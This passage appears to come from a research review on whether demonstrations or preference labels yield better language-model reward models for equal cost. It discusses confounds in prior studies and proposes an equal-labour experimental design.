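The main experiments on language models don't show whether demonstrations or preference labels give a better model for the same money. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with other methods that use demonstrations. RARO's and RAL's main comparisons were with verifiers. SPIN and the DPO baseline used similar amounts of data, but models had produced both the demonstrations and the preference labels.

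Sun and van der Schaar's helpfulness test comes closest to comparing equal amounts of data, with 42,700 demonstrations and 43,800 labelled pairs. The preference-trained reward did slightly better, but the demonstrations came from a stronger model than the answers that annotators had compared, so the two datasets differed greatly in quality.

Equal numbers of labels and demonstrations also don't take equal time to collect. If comparing two answers takes one minute and writing a good one takes fifteen, 1,000 hours of work yields 60,000 labels or 4,000 demonstrations. A fair test would give two similar groups of people the same prompts and the same number of hours, and have one group write answers while the other compares a model's drafts. Each dataset would then train a reward model of the same size, with the same reinforcement learning afterwards. The evaluation would need to include factual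 checks and dangerous requests as well as win rates, which favour training on labels.
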